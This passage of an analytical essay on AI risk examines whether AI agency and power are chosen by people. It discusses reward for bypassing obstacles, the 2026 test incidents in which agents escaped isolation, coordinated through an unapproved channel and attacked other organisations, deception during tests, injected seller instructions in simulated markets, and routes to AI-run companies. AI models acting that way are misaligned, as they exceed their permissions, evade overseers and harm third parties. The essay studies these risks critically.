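A calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose a task has 50 steps, each with a 1% chance of going wrong. An agent that gives up at the first problem finishes about 61% of its attempts (0.99^50). An agent that finds a way round half of its problems finishes about 78% (0.995^50). If the task has 200 steps, the figures are 13% and 37%. Training that rewards finished tasks will therefore strengthen the habit of getting round problems, especially when the tasks are longer.

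The reward alone doesn't distinguish a file that is missing from one the agent is forbidden to open. Developers can penalise an agent for breaking rules, but only when the grading system detects the violation. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) separate the risk that training produces unintended behaviour from the risk of misuse, because unintended behaviour can arise even if everyone involved has good intentions.

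Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that reinforcement learning towards a single objective over a long period is notorious for this problem, and mention a program that learned to steer a racing boat in circles, collecting points, instead of finishing the race. They argue that developers can choose not to train agents this way, and that in the real world such agents will be more ineffective than dangerous. For example, a robot that stole paperclips because someone asked it to fetch them quickly would fail its early tests, and its makers would redesign it.

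Their first answer is correct, but it moves the decision from the operator to the developer. Their second is less convincing now, because developers train agents on long tasks with automatic scoring, and METR's measurements suggest that these agents succeed at many tasks that would take a skilled person hours. An agent that completes such tasks can still bypass obstacles that its user would have wanted it to respect.

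There is some evidence that models differ in this way even when nobody asks them to do something they shouldn't. In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported on simulated tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. According to The Next Web, in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed attacks on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's protective filters were off for the Astra tests, so the figures don't describe the product customers use. They also count only completed attacks, so part of the increase may come from greater skill rather than a stronger tendency to attack.

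### A choice with many owners

Even if people choose how far each agent acts alone, one person rarely makes the whole choice. One company trains the model, another may write the software that runs it in a loop, a third buys the product, and an employee there connects it to customer records. Each may assume that another has dealt with the risks.

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility between a "provider", who develops a system, and a "deployer", who uses it. Osmond and Jego argue that this division doesn't work for agents. If a deployer downloads an open-weight model, whose file anyone can copy, and runs it in a loop with access to a live database, the deployer has changed what kind of system it is. Yet the deployer didn't train the model, and the provider may never learn what the deployer built.

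Open-weight models also let people make the choice privately, since the developer can't monitor or withdraw other people's copies. Anyone with a copy can remove the approval steps and train the model further to refuse less. If even a few reckless people want agents without limits, it does not help much that most operators are careful.

Karnofsky answered a similar worry in 2012. He argued that a programmer who releases an agent to gain power is ignoring ordinary caution, so the remedy is security that stops people from launching unsafe agents. But that security would have to cover everyone with a capable model and enough computers to run it.

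Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to make AI widely available because they worry more about a few companies or governments having too much power. They acknowledge that this would be the wrong policy if AI turned out to be uncontrollable, and they call the tension inescapable. Wide availability makes their argument about deployment harder to rely on, since more people would decide how far AI acts alone. But many separate agents with limited access may do less damage than one that controls almost every device, and defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses in their own systems.

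### Agents that acted during tests

To train and test agents, developers have to let them act, so an agent can do harm before any customer uses it. Yudkowsky and Soares mention an early case in which OpenAI's o1 model got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. In 2026, agents under test reached other organisations.

From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, which also investigated, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel that OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR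 thought the main motive was to find out how the test was scored.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that code from one of the models ran on 15 systems. In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

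At least one AI agent has evaded its restrictions during training. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past limits on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused other work on its most capable models. The Associated Press also reported that OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites over the summer.

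People who think agency is chosen at deployment can reasonably reply that staff at these companies decided to run the tests, gave the agents their tools, and chose how to isolate and monitor them. In effect, the companies deployed agents on their own premises and did it badly. The remedies are also the ones Narayanan and Kapoor recommend for any operator, such as giving each system less access and monitoring it more closely.

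This reply works only if the meaning of deployment is widened to include testing, and in that case no one can develop an agent without deploying it. Narayanan and Kapoor infer from their distinction that people don't have to "fret as much" about how fast capabilities develop. That inference is weaker if developing a more capable agent means letting it act before anyone knows what it will do. The incidents are also evidence against Drexler's expectation that basic AI research could be fast and automated without being dangerous, as long as people managed the applications carefully.

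A mistake in setting up the test also doesn't explain everything that followed. Somebody at OpenAI was responsible for the gap in the isolation, but as far as anyone has reported, nobody there chose to have 700 agents attack another company through it. An ordinary program with the same access would not have attacked, because nobody had written instructions for it to do so.

The incidents are weaker evidence against the general claim that people can stay in control. OpenAI stopped the September run and moved to contain the July agents once it had identified them, so neither case seems to have been a full loss of control. The failures also led the companies to change how they work. But OpenAI took a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended to work out that its own agents were probably behind it, and until then it could not decide what to do about them.

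Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to give an AI system important work only after it has proved reliable in less important work. This is probably still the best procedure available, but it works only if failures in the early stages do little harm. A hacking test, for example, needs to run on an isolated computer with no route to the internet.

### Who chooses what

Agency combines goal-directedness and autonomy, and only autonomy is mostly chosen at deployment. Operators choose it by deciding which tools and permissions an agent has and which steps need approval. Developers have much more influence than operators over goal-directedness, through training, but they don't choose it precisely.

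The premise that advanced AI has goals and acts on its own is therefore partly a prediction about what people will do. Critics have good reason to expect capable models to pursue goals persistently, at least as long as developers train them on long tasks. They have less reason to treat autonomy as inevitable, since one firm can use a model only to draft payments while another lets the same model send them. But competition affects how much autonomy a firm can withhold without losing ground to its rivals, and people with open-weight models can ignore any limits the large companies agree on.

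Developers make the most important choice, because they decide how to train a model and are the first to let it act. In 2026, some of them made that choice without knowing what their agents could access.

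## Whether capability brings power without anyone granting it

According to the second reply to the goallessness objection, even an AI agent that has goals and acts alone can do only limited harm if nobody has given it access to anything important. Competition may push firms to let their agents act without approval, but banks, regulators and other firms still decide what those agents can access.

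### Capability and power

A surgeon who loses her licence is as capable as before, but she has lost most of her power because no hospital will let her operate. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the effects of AI depend far more on its power to change its environment than on its intelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is human history. People today are biologically much like their distant ancestors, but better tools and more knowledge let them change the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor also see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI.

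Narayanan and Kapoor describe the feared loss of control in two steps. Growing capability first gives AI systems more power, and the powerful systems then escape control. People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they work on alignment, hoping that even very powerful AI will act as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable AI from gaining that much power.

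Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system is partly a recommendation. They write in their later guide that these limits "are (and should be) external", and somebody has to maintain them.

A new drug faces two kinds of external limit. An AI system might design the drug in an hour, but doctors would still need months to find out whether patients recover, and the maker would need a regulator's approval to sell it. Redesigning the AI would not make patients recover sooner, but a more capable system may be better at influencing the people who decide on approval.

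### The argument in premises

Narayanan and Kapoor don't set their argument out formally, but the part of the essay on risks comes to this:

1. An AI system needs access to money, systems or authority to gain dangerous power.
2. Organisations grant access in steps, and only after reliable work at lower stakes.
3. Unsafe systems fail the early steps.
4. So unsafe systems don't gain dangerous power, however capable they are.

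They are most confident about the second premise, which they call "a fundamental feature of how organizations adopt technology". A hospital, for instance, might let an AI system transcribe notes, then flag risky prescriptions, and only much later prescribe drugs. They also want defences that don't depend on this process, such as better cybersecurity. They admit that a very large company could do enormous damage before its carelessness put it out of business.

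### Power that nobody granted

No other species granted humans their power, and chimpanzees, who had the same sticks and stones, never gained comparable power. The history that Narayanan and Kapoor cite does partly support their view, because people had modern brains for tens of thousands of years before they could alter the climate. The comparison with AI is also loose, because other species couldn't lock humans out of what they needed, whereas somebody already owns, and often guards, nearly everything an AI system would need.

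Cases in which some people took power from others are closer precedents. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, discussed three of them in a 2020 essay, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. Afonso de Albuquerque took Goa, Malacca and Hormuz between 1510 and 1515, with at most a few thousand men each time, which gave Portugal a hold on much of the Indian Ocean's trade.

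Kokotajlo concluded that a small force can sometimes conquer a large region quickly, even if its technology and cunning are only somewhat better. He thought this made it less implausible that an AI system with few resources could take over. Readers objected that much of the conquest of the Americas was due to smallpox, and he added that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos and disruption. The Portuguese made conquests in Asia without such help from disease, but they took only a few ports rather than an empire.

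Much of the conquerors' power did come from people who granted it. Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs fought beside Cortés, and the Aztec ruler Moctezuma received him in the capital as a guest. Each gave him something for their own reasons, without meaning to give him control of Mexico, but together they gave him more power than any of them would have agreed to. Firms could make the same mistake with an AI agent if each considered only the access it gave.

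Cortés's superior, Governor Diego Velázquez of Cuba, also tried to take his authority away. He cancelled Cortés's command before the ships left, but Cortés sailed anyway. In 1520 Velázquez sent a larger force to arrest him. Cortés attacked it at night, captured its commander and recruited most of its soldiers.

The first premise is true, but weaker than it looks. Power does require access, but people have gained access by force, fraud and alliance as well as by earning trust. The closest AI agents come to force is hacking, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. An agent with money might also buy what it needs.

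### Access granted in haste

Organisations don't always wait for a good record before they grant access. Scott Alexander and his colleagues made this point in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. They think Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious adopters, such as hospitals, while the least cautious set the pace of adoption.

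Their example is Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. In July 2025, after an update, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted violent sexual fantasies. xAI took it down briefly and then restored it, and people kept using it to check facts. The same summer, the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, including xAI.

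If access came in steps, Grok's failure on a social network should have delayed more important work, but it doesn't seem to have. However, a contract doesn't put a chatbot in charge of anything, and Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. That is a large exception, since Alexander and his colleagues consider the military one of the three adopters that matter most, along with the government and the AI companies.

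The two sides also disagree about how much doctors rely on AI. Alexander and his colleagues cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust figures of this kind. They point to an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but the survey counted uses such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

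Even the higher figure mostly describes doctors who take advice but still make the decision themselves, so it isn't evidence that AI has gained much authority. It is better evidence against the idea that institutions control each step. According to Alexander, who is a doctor, this use has mostly bypassed the institutions. No committee first checked that ChatGPT was reliable on easier cases. The second premise therefore describes regulated products, such as medical devices, much better than individual professionals' use of chatbots.

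### What a clean record can show

The third premise requires the early tasks to reveal how a system would behave later. A system may behave differently when it detects a test, so good work at low stakes does not guarantee good work at high stakes. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers can look for deception by examining the inside of a model and by using other AI systems, and further defences can limit the damage if they miss it.

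A system that isn't deceptive at all may still fail rarely, and a short trial can easily miss rare failures. Suppose a system completes n independent tasks without a serious failure. The highest failure rate p that is still reasonably compatible with this record, at the usual 95% level of confidence, satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

Even after the system completes 1,000 tasks without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. At that rate, the firm would see about 300 serious failures if it gave the system 100,000 tasks with higher stakes. This assumes that the higher-stakes tasks resemble the earlier ones. If they are harder, or give the system opportunities it didn't have before, the record is even less informative. Granting access in steps is still worthwhile, because it lets the firm catch common failures while they do little harm.

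### Control without alignment

If an unsafe system can get through the early steps, people need ways to control it afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor think ordinary security measures can control it even if it isn't aligned. Alexander and his colleagues agree that control is valuable while AI is close to human level, because it gives people time to find something better, but they doubt it would work on AI far more capable than people.

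They borrow a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides the world's attackers into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and everybody else. A good password and some care with email will stop everybody else, but nothing will stop Mossad. Ordinary security also assumes that people know who their friends are. Nobody worries that their spam filter is plotting against them. An intelligence agency can't assume this about its own staff, so it checks their loyalty as well as securing its computers. Alexander and his colleagues compare alignment to making sure that Mossad doesn't want to kill you in the first place.

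They make a similar objection to using AI for defence. If the defender's AI and the attacker's AI are both misaligned, the two systems might make a deal.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their guide that this response "mostly talks past us", and declined to rebut it point by point. They complained that Alexander treats self-improving AI as the central question, whereas they think external bottlenecks would remain however much AI improved itself. Alexander also argues that evolution had no reason to make people perfect forecasters, but they never claimed that people were. They had in mind trained people with good tools and data.

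The complaint about evolution is fair, but Alexander also argues that the best human forecasters have kept improving as their methods improved, and he sees no reason why today's best should be the limit. The guide also doesn't address his comparison with Mossad, the part of his reply most relevant to control.

Still, both sides agree that control depends on how capable AI becomes. Alexander and his colleagues accept that ordinary controls might work indefinitely if AI stayed fairly limited. Narayanan and Kapoor say that control is much easier if AI never becomes meaningfully more capable than people working with AI, "especially if superhuman persuasion turns out to be an unfounded concern". Their dispute about control is therefore largely about how far AI can outperform skilled people, and Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions about that.

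### Two predictions from April 2025

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly humans working in teams with simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They reasoned that much of the error in such tasks is unavoidable and that people already perform close to the limit of what is possible.

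The abilities to persuade and to predict both matter for power. A system that could persuade a bank clerk to approve a transfer would get past a safeguard that depends on the clerk, and one that could predict how rivals and regulators would respond could plan around their responses.

### Persuasion

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 text conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted with a human or an AI persuader, without being told which, and rated their agreement again. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something non-political.

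The human persuaders included the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Professional canvassers also took part, and they had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

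| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. This coaching made no statistically significant difference to how persuasive they were. The AI normally replied almost instantly with about 294 words, whereas the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the AI had to write at human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

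The AI seems to have won by making more factual claims, about 37 per conversation compared with 12 when it was slowed down. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI an extra 21.3 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

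These results don't meet the terms of the prediction, because nobody in these experiments had to act against their own interests in any serious way. Participants lost nothing by changing an opinion in a survey, and giving away part of a £1 bonus cost them very little. Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed a similar test with a £20 bonus, arguing that people often give to charity voluntarily.

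But the results undermine the reasoning behind the prediction. If trained people were close to the limit of persuasion, an AI system shouldn't have beaten champion debaters by such a margin. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that human slowness is irrelevant in most areas, but here speed and volume seem to account for most or all of the AI's advantage.

The implications for gatekeepers are less clear. A bank clerk has rules to follow and colleagues to ask, and has little reason to chat with a stranger for 14 minutes, the typical length of the political conversations. The effects also faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect any effect on donations. But fading offers little protection if the clerk has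 already sent the money. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that AI has to reach people before it can persuade them, and that platforms can demand proof of identity. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on external limits of this kind.

### Forecasting

When Narayanan and Kapoor made their prediction, human forecasters were clearly ahead of AI. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professionals' lead over AI systems on the forecasting platform Metaculus grew from about 9 points in late 2024 to 20 in the second quarter of 2025. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) reported that professionals were still ahead and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027.

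By July, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, on at least one benchmark, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute warned that it had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts from a single point in the past. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter, but the objection is sound.

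Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the market price before they answer. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that no forecaster, human or AI, had reliably beaten that price by August. Forecasters may therefore score well on these questions partly by staying close to the price.

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions ranged from the price of oil to whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. The winning system's developer, Jeffrey Liang, said he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

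The Cup doesn't meet the terms of the prediction either. Its questions covered much more than geopolitics, and its human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best or working in teams. It tests forecasts over about four months, while many institutions need to look years ahead. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, describes recent tournament results as closer to exhibition matches than strict head-to-head contests. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, on Astral Codex Ten, reports that experts think AI is still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market.

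Narayanan and Kapoor should also expect rough parity. If people are already close to the limit, AI should catch up with them and then stop improving. The prediction would fail if AI pulled well ahead of trained teams. The new round of superforecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute plans for autumn 2026 should be a fairer test.

However, the prediction's value as a test depends on which tools the human team may use. The essay allows "simple automated tools", but in the guide Narayanan and Kapoor say that advances in AI can improve both sides of the comparison. If the team may use the best AI forecaster available, it can always copy that system's answer, so AI could outperform the team only when the people made the answer worse. The prediction would then be nearly certain to come true, but its success would no longer show whether people could spot a bad forecast from a system they were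 supposed to control.

### How far gatekeeping lowers the risk

In the calculation with invented numbers, the risk stood at 8.9% after the evidence about corporations, if they count as having stayed under control. Most of that came from the 20% estimate that doesn't depend on the record of past technologies. Gatekeeping could lower this estimate directly. Suppose it would cut the 20% to 5% if the argument for it is sound, and that the argument has an even chance of being sound. The estimate becomes

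0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 20% = 12.5%

With w, the chance that the causes of past safety also hold for AI, still at 0.58, the total risk is

0.58 × 1% + 0.42 × 12.5% ≈ 5.8%

So an argument with an even chance of being sound lowers the risk by about 3 percentage points, roughly twice as much as the arguments about controllers, animals and corporations did together. An even chance is too high if people grant access as casually as Alexander believes. If the chance were one in five, the total risk would be about 7.7%.

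## Whether institutions can still withhold power when AI acts through markets

Markets are a problem for the claim that AI gains power only when somebody grants it. Someone who wants to open a pharmacy has to satisfy a regulator that they are fit to run one, but to rent a shop, buy a van or hire an accountant, they mostly need money. Each seller grants the buyer something, but usually only needs to know that the payment will go through. Hardly any seller considers what the buyer could do with all its purchases together.

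The Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025) quotes Narayanan as saying in a podcast interview that the environment in which people deploy an AI system "is something that we control". This is true of a hospital, whose managers can decide which records an AI system may open. Nobody controls a market that way, and a buyer turned down by one supplier can try another. Some sellers, such as those of explosives and prescription drugs, have to check who is buying. But almost anyone with a payment card can buy small amounts of computing power, which an AI system needs to run.

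### From the user's instruction to settlement

The people who designed card payments assumed that a person would press the button. When an agent presses it, the seller can't tell whether the user authorised that particular purchase or the agent misunderstood the request, and it is unclear who should pay for a mistake, according to the documentation for AP2, a protocol for agent payments that Google released in September 2025. AP2 deals with this through mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has authorised.

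Suppose a user asks an agent to find two concert tickets for at most £150. Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained* describes what happens next. The agent fills in one mandate for the contents of the basket and another for the payment. It passes both to a screen that no AI controls, where the user reads and signs them. The user's wallet provider and the card network, if there is one, check the payment mandate, and the agent receives a payment credential. The agent gives the seller the credential and the basket mandate. The seller checks that the basket is the one it offered, then requests payment. If the user's bank approves, the banks usually settle within a few days.

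| Step | Who can refuse | What they normally check |
|---|---|---|
| The user instructs the agent | The user, or the company that runs the agent | Whether the purchase suits the user and the company's rules allow it |
| The agent approaches the seller | The seller, or the platform that hosts its shop | Whether this is an approved agent or an unknown bot |
| The agent asks for a payment credential | The wallet provider or card network | Whether the signature is valid and the purchase is within the mandate |
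| The seller asks for the money | The user's bank | Whether there is enough money and no sign of fraud |
| The banks settle | The seller's bank, which can hold the money back | Whether the seller looks dishonest or insolvent |
| Somebody disputes the purchase | The user's bank, or a court | Whether the user authorised it and the seller delivered |

Any of the institutions involved in a purchase could stop it or reverse it afterwards. They are well placed to catch an agent that spends money without its user's permission, but much less useful when the user has given the agent a large budget and broad instructions, because every signature will then be valid. None of them is responsible for checking whether an agent is acquiring too much.

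The user's own check can also come long before the purchase. In April 2026 Google added support for payments made while the user is absent (Nawrocki, 2026, *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). The user signs an instruction in advance, such as to buy tickets the moment they go on sale, and the agent later pays without anyone seeing the final basket first.

### How far agent payments have got

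Companies have built most of these checks but are still testing how they work together. In October 2025 Visa introduced a protocol that lets approved agents identify themselves to sellers with a cryptographic signature, so that sellers don't block them along with malicious bots (Help Net Security, *Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions*, 2025). Google has since handed AP2 to an industry body, the FIDO Alliance (2026), which is developing it together with a similar framework from Mastercard. The mandates protect a purchase only if both the seller and the agent's platform support them, according to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of a related standard for online shopping.

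By November 2026, more than 175 card issuers in 45 markets had joined Visa's programme to prepare for payments by AI agents, and over 140 sellers, payment firms and others had joined its new branch for businesses that accept them (Visa, 2026). Purchases by agents were still few. Mastercard's chief executive said on its third-quarter earnings call that the numbers were not yet significant, though they were rising every week (The Paypers, *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*).

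The most relevant plan for gatekeeping is "Know Your Agent", which Visa, Mastercard and the Singapore payments company Ant International announced in September 2026. According to RTTNews' *Ant International, Mastercard, Visa Collaborate On Know-Your-Agent Framework* (2026), they want to link every agent to a verified operator, cardholder or business, assess the agent's security and behaviour, and then monitor it. This would make buying a little more like getting a licence, because somebody would judge the agent as well as the payment. But according to the Swedish news site Realtid's *Betaljättarnas drag*, the companies have published no timetable or technical specification and haven't settled who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing.

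Payment networks can cut off much of an organization's funding when they choose to. In December 2010 Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, which had begun publishing secret American diplomatic cables. WikiLeaks said it lost 95% of its revenue. But it started taking donations in bitcoin the following year, and in 2013 Iceland's Supreme Court ordered Visa's local partner to process its payments again.

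An AI agent could use cryptocurrency too. A wallet needs no bank account, and any person or program with its private key can spend what is in it. The companies that issue the main dollar-linked tokens can freeze them, but nobody can freeze bitcoin. Most shops, landlords and data centres still want ordinary money, so an agent that relied on bitcoin could buy from far fewer sellers.

### Agents as shopkeepers and customers

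In a 2025 experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and the AI safety testing company Andon Labs had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payments. The model chose the stock, set prices, searched the web, kept notes and chatted with customers. It could also email wholesalers, but Andon Labs' staff answered those emails. They also restocked the shelves for an hourly fee.

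The agent lost money. It ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost about $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a while told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Nearly all its customers worked at Anthropic, and they talked it into discounts and free items.

In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, it switched to newer models, gave the agent better tools for tracking stock and costs, added machines in New York and London, and appointed another AI agent as chief executive. After these changes, the shop rarely made a weekly loss. The chief executive deserves little of the credit, because it approved about eight requests for leniency towards customers for every one it refused. Anthropic thought that making the shopkeeper follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price, helped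 more. Both agents also supported a plan to buy onions for January at a price fixed in advance, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 law bans onion futures in the United States.

Project Vend is weak evidence about whether institutions can refuse to deal with an AI agent, since Anthropic had arranged for everyone to deal with it. But it does show how an agent can use money in place of other kinds of access. The agent couldn't fill the shelves itself, so it paid people to do it. Its main weakness was that people could talk it out of its money, and this had become much less serious within a year.

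*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a whole market in which 100 agents shopped for customers and 300 represented businesses such as restaurants. The best models came close to the ideal result for customers if the search tool showed them the right businesses, but did worse when they had more options. Every model tended to accept the first offer, which gave speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. Some models also followed instructions that dishonest sellers had hidden in their messages and sent those sellers all their payments, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack.

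These models are now old, and newer ones may shop more carefully. But the result matters because customers can withhold power too. A firm that sells bad goods normally loses customers' money and, with it, some of its power. If agents buy from whoever answers first, that check weakens without any institution deciding to weaken it.

### Companies without people

An AI agent can't normally own what it buys. The law treats it as a tool, so the person or company using it owns the purchases and is the one to sue if something goes wrong. A company is a legal person, but people usually own and run it. In Delaware, where many large American companies register, the directors must be human.

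The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that people could drop out. His method uses a limited liability company, whose owners are called members and write its rules in an operating agreement:

1. Someone founds the company and becomes its only member.
2. The operating agreement commits the company to do whatever a particular program decides.
3. The founder resigns, leaving the company without members.

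The program isn't a legal person, but the company is, so the company can own property and sign contracts on the program's instructions. Many American states dissolve a company that has had no members for a few months. Bayern thinks a founder could draft the company's documents to avoid these rules in some states, or have two companies own each other. Other lawyers doubt a court would accept this, and no court is known to have approved such a company.

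Idaho and Utah have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. These laws don't clearly close Bayern's loophole, because his method doesn't require the state to treat the program as a person. Banks are probably a bigger obstacle, because they generally have to record who owns and controls a company before they open an account, and a company without members would have no owner to name.

An AI system could more easily control a company through a willing human, who could own it on paper, sign whatever the system drafted and keep a share of the profits. Every bank and registry would find a real person with a real passport. Rules that require a human owner can therefore ensure that somebody is liable, but can't ensure that this person makes the decisions.

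### A register for AI agents

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose giving AI agents their own legal form, with a traceable owner. They imagine a household in 2030 whose AI assistant offers to speed up the internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself and consults other companies' agents, and together they connect the house to a defence contractor's network. Months later, most of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one made the decision or whom it worked for.

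Their remedy is the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI agents run. A public register would list its owners and the keys its agents use to sign for it. The agent in charge would hold a master key and could issue weaker ones, for example to let another agent spend up to $100. A seller would check the signature against the register in a fraction of a second, and a purchase beyond the agent's permission would fail, much like a payment over a card's limit.

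Arbel and colleagues expect some firms to join a registration system voluntarily but don't think that would be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car had no chance to check its registration first. Agents may lie about who they are, both sides of an illegal deal may prefer secrecy, and some sellers would rather not know who they are dealing with. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to require agents to register when they act in public and businesses to check that they have, with penalties such as shared liability for businesses that don't check.

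The scheme would strengthen gatekeeping in an important area, the sale of computing power. An AI system that copied itself to another computer would still have to pay to run there, and Arbel and colleagues argue that a copy without a registered company would struggle to find a seller. This depends on sellers obeying the rules nearly everywhere, since one careless data centre could be enough to keep a copy running.

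However, the register would establish who owns an agent, which is much easier than establishing whether the agent is fit to have what it is buying. The scheme would also give AI more autonomy in exchange for being traceable. An agent with the master key could spend the company's money, sign its contracts and settle its lawsuits. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, so an owner who put in $500 would usually risk only $500, although courts could sometimes make the owner pay more. They would accept stricter liability if experience showed it was needed. The law professor Lynn LoPucki, whom they cite as an opponent, wants to ban businesses run by algorithms because he thinks criminals would be their main users.

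### Handing over control piece by piece

All these checks work only if the gatekeepers still want to use them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition could lead people to give up control a little at a time, without any AI system planning to take it.

The argument starts from the premise that economies and states serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because economies and states can't function without them. Wages have made up around 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. A government that needs workers, soldiers and taxpayers has reason to educate and listen to them. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and people's influence as customers, strikers and taxpayers would shrink with them.

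Kulveit and colleagues think that firms will hand over decisions to AI because those that keep strict human oversight will fall behind. The economy, culture and the state also affect one another, so a company that grows rich by replacing workers can spend some of the money on lobbying against laws that protect workers.

"Gradual Disempowerment" describes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, through investments or payments from the state, but make a falling share of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and materials until some people can't afford necessities.

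How quickly competition would do this depends on how much more slowly the cautious firms grow. Suppose two firms each start with half the market, and the cautious one grows by 3% a year while its rival grows by 6%. The cautious firm has 36% of the market after 20 years and 19% after 50. If the rival instead grows by 23% a year, the cautious firm is down to 14% after ten years. Governments would have decades to notice and respond in the first case, but in the second a single slow round of legislation could take up much of the time available.

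The gatekeepers are also firms, and some already automate their decisions. Banks let software approve most card payments because no person could do it in the second or two available, though people still set the rules and review doubtful cases. If AI systems took over the rules and reviews too, every refusal in the table above could come from an AI system. Even the user's refusal could, if an agent managed the household budget. The institutions could still withhold power, but AI systems would decide when to do so instead of people.

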